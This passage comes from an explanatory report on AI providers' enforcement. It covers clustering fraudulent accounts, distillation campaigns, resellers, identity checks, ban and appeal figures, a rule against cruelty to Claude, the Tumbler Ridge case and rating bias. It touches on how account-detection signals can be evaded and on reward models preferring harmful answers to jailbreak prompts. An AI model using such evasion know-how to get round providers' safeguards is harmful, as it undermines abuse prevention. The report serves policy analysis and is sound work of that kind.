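- a network address, which may serve a whole university
- timing, such as accounts that are always active in turn
- content, such as long prompts with the same odd wording

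A provider can draw these connections as a graph, with a point for each account and a line between any two that share a signal. A cluster is a set of accounts that the lines connect, either directly or through other accounts. In this invented example, a reseller runs three of the six accounts:

| Account | Network | Card | Device | Prompt template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Library | Card 1 | Laptop 1 | None |
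| Ben | Library | Card 2 | Laptop 2 | None |
| Chloe | Home | Card 2 | Tablet 1 | None |
| Reseller 1 | Library | Card 3 | Phone 1 | Template X |
| Reseller 2 | VPN | Card 3 | Phone 1 | Template X |
| Reseller 3 | VPN | Card 4 | Phone 1 | Template X |

If one shared signal is enough to link two accounts, all six accounts form a single cluster. Ana and Ben use the same library as one of the reseller's accounts, and Chloe pays with the same family card as Ben. Chloe shares no signal with the reseller's accounts, but she would lose her account if the provider banned the whole cluster. If a link requires two shared signals, only the reseller's accounts remain connected.

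Counting shared signals is still crude, because some signals are much more common than others. If 2,000 accounts use the same mobile network IP address, that address connects 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs of accounts, nearly all of them run by people who don't know each other. A payment card used by three accounts connects only three pairs. A provider should therefore give a signal less weight the more accounts share it.

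Even a correct link is not evidence of abuse. A family that shares a card, a tablet and a home connection would easily be linked by the two-signal test. The provider still needs to know what the accounts did, and should check each account's own record before banning it along with the others.

### Linking accounts by timing and content

Card numbers and devices can't link accounts if the operator uses different ones for each, but the timing of requests still may. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies software that distributes work across many accounts. Typically, a fixed number of worker programs each send a request, wait for the answer and then send another, often from a different account. The accounts take turns, so the number in use at any moment hardly changes.

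One of Khilar's measures compares this number's variance with the variances of the individual accounts:

R = variance of the number of accounts in use / sum of each account's own variance

If 40 independent users are each active 20% of the time, each has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. On average, eight users are active at once, usually between about 3 and 13. The variance of that number is also 6.4, so R is 1. If eight worker programs share the 40 accounts and never pause, exactly eight accounts are always in use. The number doesn't vary, so R is 0.

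Timing worked best for extending an existing investigation. Khilar started with 20% of the accounts in a group and used timing to rank every other account on the service. For several kinds of group, a random remaining member ranked above a random outsider 92% to 100% of the time, after only 20 minutes of data. Searching real production logs for planted groups failed when there were no known members to start from. In Khilar's tests, a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts had timing that looked just like a campaign's.

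Linking accounts by their content has similar strengths and weaknesses. In the chat logs, 94% to 100% of the accounts that Khilar's group monitor flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A related method found nearly all of a campaign's accounts when Khilar gave it 30% of them and the campaign's true size. However, the planted accounts made up at least 14% of those under observation. When they made up 2.5% or less, no method both detected campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. On a large service, the share would usually be far smaller.

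The group monitor also mistook honest work for extraction. When a few accounts put a standard set of maths problems to the model, as a customer might do to evaluate it, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. Better software cannot entirely solve this problem. If an innocent group sometimes behaves exactly like a campaign, then:

chance of detecting the campaign ≤ accepted false-alarm rate / share of weeks with such an innocent group

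Suppose students with the same homework deadline look just like a campaign in 20% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. The provider can then detect the campaign at most 0.01 / 0.20 = 5% of the time. To do better, it needs other evidence that distinguishes the two.

### Networks for copying models

The largest known networks of fraudulent accounts are used for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a keen developer could easily reach.

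DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

The companies got much of their access from proxy services, which resell it through their own accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

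The reported scale has since grown. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The campaign may have expanded, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after June.

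When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking accounts may identify the reseller but not the customer who sent a particular request. In another case, Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. Its logins came through the same proxies as a banned group of accounts, and the account turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

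Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together, but it sees only the traffic that reaches Claude. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see, because the campaigns are spread over several providers.

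The accused labs have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese embassy called a similar accusation from the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for the attributions because it is in the providers' own logs.

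### The market for resold access

Resellers also serve individuals who want a discount, anonymity or a model that is unavailable in their country. In 2026 Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, found advertisements for more than half a dozen such services and reported discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. The operators of one service had accidentally exposed its user count, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active.

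That service said it pooled accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offers new cloud customers, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. The reseller would therefore earn $5 to $15 from $100 of credit. Amazon offers another $100 to customers who complete certain activities, which could raise the income to as much as $30 per account. As with rigging a public ranking, the cost of each account matters. A sign-up check that cost the reseller more than $30 per account would make the scheme unprofitable, even if the reseller could pass it every time.

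Fraudsters have reason to put more effort into getting larger credits. Another service claimed to run on credits for start-ups, which range from $25,000 to $100,000 at Anthropic and go up to $350,000 at Google. Even if resold at 5% of the official price, $25,000 of credit would bring in $1,250, enough to pay for a fairly convincing fake company. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploit its programmes for start-ups, educational accounts and security researchers, and it has tightened its checks on all three.

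Okta also studied a company that offers free trials of an AI video service. The company received 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses, or about 420 per address, and bots probably made most of them. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an Okta summary, gives the period as one month, but the full research gives dates three years apart. The period matters for setting a limit, because an address with 420 attempts in a month is very suspicious, whereas one with 11 a month might belong to a university.

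Some resellers sell access to stolen accounts instead. Kirk describes a software architect billed $25,000 for unauthorised use and an organisation billed nearly $1 million. A stolen account has a real owner, a valid card and an ordinary history, so it may pass checks that a new account would fail. The theft can also link the innocent owner to the thief's cluster of accounts, which is another reason not to ban clusters automatically.

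### Identity checks and their costs

A provider can make new accounts harder to open by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic introduced such checks in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes the company as saying they apply to a "small number of cases". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. People who verify an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Signs of resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger a check. Anthropic bans accounts that fail, though users get several attempts and can ask for help.

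These checks should hurt discount resellers more than large companies. If each usable identity cost $20 (an invented price), a reseller earning $15 per account would lose money. At that price, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $480,000, or about three cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. A company that badly wanted the answers could afford that, although it would have to pay again after every ban.

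An identity check is a brief nuisance for most honest users. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* shows that Anthropic's original page gave the typical time as under five minutes. But some people cannot pass. Anthropic refuses expired documents, temporary paper IDs, digital driving licences and student cards, so a refugee with an expired passport may have nothing acceptable. In June users could take the selfie with a computer's webcam, but the current instructions specify a phone with a camera.

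People who need anonymity may have a valid passport but good reasons not to show it. Persona, the company that runs the checks, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example during an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data or share it for marketing, but it may have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. A dissident or whistleblower might therefore reasonably decide not to use Claude.

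Other services run similar checks, often to establish age. Persona also verifies ages for ChatGPT and, on the games platform Roblox, estimates users' ages from their faces. Using one supplier for several services concentrates sensitive records in one place. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* says the US Government Accountability Office has raised this risk about identity verification more generally. The article adds that Anthropic had not said what share of its users would face a check.

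Okta recommends requiring passkeys, cryptographic keys that let people sign in without a password. A passkey does not reveal the user's name, so it protects privacy much better than a passport does. Okta has not seen a passkey used in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey support, and its finding is weak evidence if few of the targeted services required passkeys. Providers could also offer a limited service to people who cannot or will not identify themselves, and require ID only for large free credits and the riskiest capabilities.

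### Travellers, resellers and behaviour

*False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, argues that signals such as location, device and payment region penalise the wrong people. Someone who travels with two laptops and pays with a foreign card looks irregular, while a professional reseller can give every account a consistent address, card and device. The post offers no data on how often this happens, but the concern about resellers is realistic, because Anthropic found that many of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts used connections that looked like ordinary home connections.

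The post recommends judging how people use their accounts over time. An individual user has to read the answers, sleeps at night and often returns to the same project. A reseller tries to sell as much of each account's allowance as possible, so the account may be busy all day with unrelated subjects. The US agencies similarly recommend comparing an account's usage with what its subscription would suggest, and looking for new accounts that immediately use the maximum.

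Keeping each account's usage as low as a normal user's costs a reseller money. Suppose a reseller uses 95% of each account's allowance but would have to stay below 20% to look ordinary (both figures are invented). It would need almost five times as many accounts to serve the same customers. By contrast, it can keep an account's apparent location consistent without losing sales.

Behaviour can also be misleading. Someone who subscribes the day before a deadline and uses the full allowance at once may look like a reseller. A developer whose agents run overnight may too.

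Judging behaviour also requires a long record of each user's activity. To recognise that a user keeps returning to one novel or one company's code, a provider has to keep some record of the subject for months. Timing reveals less than subject matter, and Khilar's method needed only two timestamps per request, but a long series of timestamps still shows when somebody sleeps and works. Users who delete their chats would have the least evidence of ordinary work, so a careless system could treat the deletion as a sign of guilt. Providers should count a long, consistent history in a traveller's favour without treating its absence as suspicious.

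### False reports against innocent users

Coordinated groups sometimes try to get a person banned from a social platform by flooding the company with false complaints. In 2021, for example, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had used false reports to try to get critics of the government banned from its platforms.

It is unclear whether anyone has organised a campaign of false reports against users of an AI assistant. The closest example in OpenAI's *Scam operations* concerns a social platform. After WhatsApp banned a scam centre's fake investment groups, the scammers wrote messages blaming false reports by a competitor. OpenAI thinks this was probably an excuse, so the messages are not evidence that anyone filed false reports.

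Assistants are less exposed to this attack because strangers normally cannot see a user's conversations and so have little to report. The risk is greater when people publish a chat or release a public app built on a model. Even then, a provider that has kept the conversation can check the complaint against it.

Account clustering can also help providers handle false reports. If 200 complaints come from accounts with the same card and device, the provider should treat them as one lead to investigate rather than 200 independent reports. But it should not dismiss them just because the accounts are connected. Pupils who report a classmate's abusive chatbot may all be using the same school network and telling the truth.

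## Warnings, bans, appeals and reports to the police

A provider that suspects a user of abuse can respond in ways that range from withholding one answer to calling the police. In its usage policy, Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access if it suspects a violation. The policy sets the same condition for a warning as for a termination, so Anthropic's staff have to decide how strong a suspicion each step needs.

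| Response | What the provider does | What a mistake costs an innocent user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Withholds one answer | The answer |
| Delay | Holds an answer back during an extra check | Some waiting, or the answer if the check fails |
| Warning | Tells the user or business to stop | Worry, and perhaps an internal investigation |
| Limit | Slows the service or tightens its filters | Part of the service |
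| Suspension | Closes the account for a time | Access to current work |
| Ban | Closes the account for good, unless an appeal succeeds | The account and whatever depends on it |
| Police report | Gives the conversation and the user's details to the police | Privacy, and possibly safety |

A suspension can also lock out people whose own accounts are in good standing. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. It says members locked out this way can request a review when they log in.

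### How sure a provider should be

The evidence needed for each response depends on the cost of two errors: punishing an innocent user and failing to stop an abuser. Suppose a provider scores both kinds of harm on one scale (all the figures are invented):

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is abusive | Minimum probability of abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 1 | 9 | 10% |
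| One-week suspension | 10 | 18 | 50% |
| Ban | 100 | 48 | 75% |

The last column comes from comparing each response with the next milder one:

threshold = extra harm to an innocent user / (extra harm to an innocent user + extra harm prevented)

A ban does 100 − 10 = 90 more units of harm to an innocent user than a suspension does, and prevents 48 − 18 = 30 more units of harm by an abuser. A ban is therefore better than a suspension only if the probability that the user is an abuser is above 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%. Comparing a ban with doing nothing would give a lower threshold, 100 / 148 = 68%, and would lead to too many bans. At a probability of 70%, for example, a ban is better than doing nothing, but a suspension is better still.

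In the earlier example of a classifier followed by a review, precision was 80% if the two checks made independent mistakes and 21% if their mistakes overlapped. With these thresholds, the provider should ban the flagged accounts at 80% precision but only warn them at 21%, so it needs to find out how much the mistakes overlap before it lets software ban anyone.

A punishment needs stronger evidence if nobody can undo it, so a fast and reliable appeal lowers the threshold for a ban. If appeals cut the harm of a mistaken ban from 100 to 40, the threshold falls to 30 / 60 = 50%.

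OpenAI can punish a customer of a business that uses its models by blocking the customer's safety identifier, the code that the business attaches to each user's requests, but it cannot lift the block afterwards. OpenAI says it may currently block identifiers over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

Suppose a tutoring company is convinced that a blocked student was only revising for a chemistry exam. The company could give the student a new code, but it would be risking its whole service. OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a business with repeated violations can lose its own access.

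OpenAI lets businesses send notices of warnings and blocks to their own support staff. It also runs a special access programme for work in the life sciences. The programme may help a university laboratory, which can apply in advance, but it is little use to a school student who has already been blocked.

Providers also have commercial reasons to ban large customers too slowly and free users too readily. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Wrongly banning somebody on a free plan, by contrast, costs a provider almost nothing.

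### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

For the second half of 2024, Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans. For the first half of 2026, it reported ten times as many.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
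| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump in 2026. A change in what it counts is unlikely to explain it. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy. It added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries in the report for late 2025, when the total was still 1.45 million.

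The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February and June 2026 don't explain it either, because together they involved about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, or 0.4% of the bans.

Automated sign-ups could produce millions of accounts, and growth in the number of users must have added some bans. If most of the new bans had fallen on bots, a smaller share of banned users would probably have appealed, but the share only fell from 3.6% to 3.5%. This is only weak evidence against the bot explanation, because people who sell accounts also have a reason to appeal.

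The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision. The published totals fit both explanations.

### Why reversals do not count the mistakes

The false-positive rate for bans is the share of innocent accounts that the provider banned. In late 2025, Anthropic reversed 3.3% of the bans that users appealed and 0.12% of all bans. Both percentages are shares of bans, not of innocent accounts, and both leave out mistaken bans that nobody appealed or that reviewers failed to correct.

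The same figures could come from a very accurate system or a much less accurate one. Anthropic might have wrongly banned 1,700 people, all of whom appealed and won. In a hypothetical alternative, it wrongly banned 72,500 people, or 5% of everyone it banned. If a tenth of them appealed and 23% of those appeals succeeded, Anthropic would still have reversed about 1,700 bans. Assuming 100 million innocent users, the false-positive rate would be 0.0017% in the first case and 0.07% in the second.

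Many wrongly banned users probably never appeal, because they switch to a rival assistant or assume that nobody reads the form. Reviewers may also restore the account of a guilty user who tells a convincing story. The number of reversed bans could therefore be higher or lower than the number of wrongful bans.

A random audit would give an estimate that doesn't depend on who appeals. The provider could draw 1,000 bans at random and give them to reviewers who do not know the original reviewer's conclusion. If they found 50 mistakes, the estimated share of wrongful bans would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. For 1.45 million bans, that range is about 53,000 to 92,000 wrongful bans. The provider could then calculate the false-positive rate by dividing the number of wrongful bans by the number of innocent users, which it can estimate from its total number of accounts.

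The provider should sample each kind of ban separately. If only 1% of bans are for violence, a simple random sample of 1,000 bans will contain about ten of them, far too few to judge a policy that may lead to police reports. The provider should also ask some of the audited users for their side, because a second reviewer who sees only the same chat may be misled in the same way as the first. Publishing the results would not give abusers any information about how the detectors work.

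### Appeals in practice

A user can appeal a ban from Claude by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual, and its half-yearly figures do not include waiting times. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data without waiting for a decision, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Being able to export data makes a mistaken ban less harmful, since a novelist who loses access to Claude may still be able to recover a manuscript.

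The harm also depends on what else the account is used for. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a developer called Noah lost a Google account in November 2026 while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Noah said the ban came during an identity check that Antigravity required. Millions of people saw the post about it, and other developers concluded that using Google's AI could lose them their email, their photos and the ability to reset their passwords for other services.

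Google restored the account within a day. It said the suspension was a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and had "nothing to do with AI usage". It added that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. It also promised to let more users recover a suspended account by text message.

If Google follows that approach, the developers' specific fear was mistaken, but a false alarm can still shut someone out of everything at once. Another developer, Ed Andersen, reported that trying to buy fried chicken with an Android phone led to a frozen Google Payments account, which stopped advertising income and payments from YouTube. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and the attention of someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. Google can help them more by stopping a problem with one service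 from spreading to the others than by answering viral posts quickly.

### Rights under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some users a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a company removes a user's content or closes their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it has to tell the user:

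- the facts behind the decision
- whether it used automated tools
- which law or term it applied
- how the user can challenge the decision

Articles 20 and 21 add requirements for online platforms, which also make users' content available to the public. Unless they are run by small companies, these platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and they cannot leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, though its decisions are not binding.

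AI assistants do not fit clearly into these categories. A public gallery of user-made chatbots looks much like an online platform. A private chat does not, because the company shows it to nobody else, but Article 17 might still cover it if the company stores it.

Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. Its overview for May to December 2025 does not list them all, but the main example is web search, where Anthropic and its search supplier block links to illegal material. A user in France whose account Anthropic closes over a private chat therefore cannot count on these rights. The user can still fill in Anthropic's appeal form, but the company offers it under its own policy and could change it.

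Explaining a ban can help abusers as well as innocent users. A reseller who learns that a shared payment card led to the ban will use more cards next time. A provider can reduce this risk by naming the rule and the relevant conversation without revealing every signal that led to the flag. A user who knows that the problem was a chat about poison on 3 May can explain that it was for a novel, but they can't do this if the notice mentions only "repeated violations".

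### Cruelty to models

Anthropic has added a new kind of violation to its usage policy, which now forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The rule comes last in a list of cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, after bans on encouraging suicide, harassing people and glorifying cruelty to animals.

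Anthropic says its rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, adds that the rule exempts ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and research. Swearing at Claude over a bug should therefore not break the rule.

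The main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation, which some versions have been able to do since August 2025. Claude is supposed to try refusing and changing the subject first, and to stay in the conversation if the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the rule does not explicitly mention bans. But Anthropic can suspend or ban users for any suspected violation of the policy.

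Goa traces the reasons to Anthropic's research on the welfare of its models. Before allowing Claude Opus 4 to end conversations, the company tested how the model reacted to abuse. The model showed a consistent aversion to harm and something resembling distress, and it tended to end abusive conversations when it could. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain and does not conclude from these tests that Claude has feelings. In April 2025 Kyle Fish, its first AI welfare researcher, put the chance that Claude or another model was conscious at roughly 15%. If there is a real chance that a model can suffer, forbidding pointless cruelty is an easy precaution.

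Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and that Anthropic's reasoning is circular because the company trains Claude on a document that treats the question as open. He also fears that people may be unable to control a powerful system that believes it has rights.

The charge of circularity is a good reason to distrust Claude's statements about itself. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a 15% to 20% chance that it was conscious, but its training may have produced that kind of answer. The charge weakens the argument from precaution less, because that argument depends on whether people have grounds for doubt, not on the model's answers. Suleyman thinks people have very few grounds for it, since in his view consciousness is probably a biological property that software cannot copy.

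Other critics object to losing control over a product they use and to treating software like a person, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026). Some people support the rule without believing that models can suffer. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, told the news agency AFP that AI systems reflect what people put into them, and that this was reason enough for the change.

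The rule will also be hard to apply accurately. In the study described earlier, two automated methods for finding mistreatment of chatbots rarely flagged the same messages, and neither could detect whether a cruel message had a purpose. Mistakes matter little while the penalty is a closed chat, but they would matter much more if Anthropic began to ban people. Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations or how often it does so wrongly.

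### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, human reviewers at OpenAI considered whether to ban the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and whether to report the teenager to the police. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account. These systems look for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

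On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured.

The earlier ban became public later that month, and Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria for police reports more flexible "several months ago". It can now report a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary said that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

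That timing suggests OpenAI loosened the criteria after it closed the case but before the shooting. O'Leary mentions no review of older bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have led to a report to the police before the shooting, though no one can know what they would have done with it. O'Leary also does not describe what Van Rootselaar wrote, so readers of the letter cannot judge whether the original decision was reasonable.

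There was a second missed opportunity. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it failed to connect Van Rootselaar to another ChatGPT account. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary promised several changes:

- better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous
- regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated flags for violence
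- a direct point of contact for Canadian police
- local sources of help for users in distress

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Canadian officials had warned OpenAI that they would regulate if it did not change.

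Victims' families have since filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in California. In September, school staff and people who were students at the time of the shooting filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

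OpenAI responded with dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 21 September British Columbia announced that it was also suing OpenAI in California, for failing to notify the authorities about Van Rootselaar's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

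### When to tell the police

A ban does little to stop somebody who is planning violence, because they can still carry out the plan, open another account or use a rival service. The provider also loses sight of them, so it can't notice if the danger grows. If a conversation is alarming enough for a ban, there is a good case for also reporting it to somebody who can intervene, such as the police.

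Police may also have information that the provider lacks. A few violent messages that seem minor to the provider might alarm an officer who knows that the writer has threatened a neighbour and has access to guns. People planning an attack have no reason to tell a chatbot when and where it will happen, so a provider that waits for those details before contacting the police will miss many planned attacks.

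The main argument against reporting users to the police earlier is the number of innocent people it would affect. In an example with invented figures, a service has 500 million users, 20 of whom are preparing to kill somebody. Its reviewers report 15 of them, along with 3,000 people who would never act, such as crime writers and people venting about an ex-husband. Only 0.5% of the reports concern a real plan. If the police stop one in ten of the real plans reported to them, they make about 2,000 mistaken inquiries for every attack they prevent.

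Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what an inquiry involves. Most people would accept 2,000 awkward phone calls to prevent a killing. If armed officers arrived at 2,000 homes, some of them belonging to people in a mental health crisis, the inquiries themselves could cause deaths. In some countries the police might use a report to persecute the user. A provider with customers worldwide therefore has good reason to set different thresholds for different places.

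Frequent reports to the police could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Someone frightened of their own anger might stop asking for help if they expected officers to visit. The provider would then lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to a helpline, and it would have less evidence about the people who are dangerous.

Reporting child abuse images takes much less guesswork than reporting violent conversations. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026, and in 12,614 of them an uploaded image had matched a known one. Reviewers of violent conversations can't simply report every match, because they have to predict what somebody will do.

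OpenAI's looser criteria seem sensible insofar as they no longer require a target, means and timing. If a provider bans somebody for violence but doesn't call the police, it can still keep the case open for a limited time, watch closely for new accounts and ask an outside specialist to review the evidence. When it changes its criteria, it should apply the new ones to recent bans as well as future ones.

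O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful figures would be the number of reports in each country, how many the police considered justified and how many led to harm to the user. Without them, neither OpenAI nor its critics can tell whether a lower threshold for reporting is preventing attacks or mostly sending police to the homes of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

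## Checking for bias against groups of users

A company's average figures can look good while one group of users gets worse answers or more false accusations. Ratings can lead to worse answers for a smaller group that wants something different from everyone else, and abuse classifiers can misclassify a group's ordinary way of writing as abuse.

### How a majority outvotes a minority

Suppose an assistant can answer in style X, which is short and chatty, or style Y, which goes step by step (all figures are invented):

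| Users | Approve of X | Approve of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group (80% of users) | 70% | 50% |
| Smaller group (20% of users) | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone | 64% | 56% |

X wins overall because 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, while Y gets 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. A company that trains on these ratings will push the assistant towards X, which only 40% of the smaller group likes. Defences against false ratings would not help, because every rating was honest.

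The smaller group loses by more if its members rate less often than other users. If they rate half as often, they supply 10 of every 90 ratings instead of 20 of every 100. Approval of X then rises to 66.7% and approval of Y falls to 53.3%, so X's lead grows from 8 points to 13. The company could count each of the smaller group's ratings twice, but that would only restore the original approval of 64% for X and 56% for Y. Y would win only if the smaller group supplied more than a third of the ratings.

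Giving each group the style it prefers would raise overall approval to 72%. An assistant can often do this by asking users what they want or remembering what they chose last time. For decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether to release a new version, the company could require a minimum approval rate in every group it can measure.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's ratings but is not given to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. As a result, some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college, while the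 only benefit to richer students is slightly less reading.

The example also shows that a vote doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose that each richer student loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and each poorer student gains 10. If 80% of the students are richer, the average student gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the richer 80% still vote against the information.

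Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model, given enough evenly spread comparisons, ranks answers by their Borda count, the election rule that also explains some of the weaknesses in Arena's ranking. They also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit. The company in the example would therefore need other evidence, such as interviews with low-income students.

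### Training methods that keep groups apart

Developers can train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained one version of their model on only one kind of choice, the answers accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores. When they mixed the two kinds without labels, that share fell to 53%, so the method detected the disagreement.

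They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreak prompts. The best version of the new method did so on 13%, but was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness. However, the hidden context in this test was the raters' instructions, not the group they belonged to. Among users who want different things, scoring by the bottom of the range could give a few people with extreme views almost a veto.

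Another approach is to personalise the reward model by giving it each user's past choices. This should help people with unusual tastes, but *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that several such models still predicted common tastes much better than rare ones. On one benchmark, a reward model with ordinary training correctly predicted 79% of the majority's choices but only 31% of the minority's. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model was often predicting that the minority wanted the same things as the majority.

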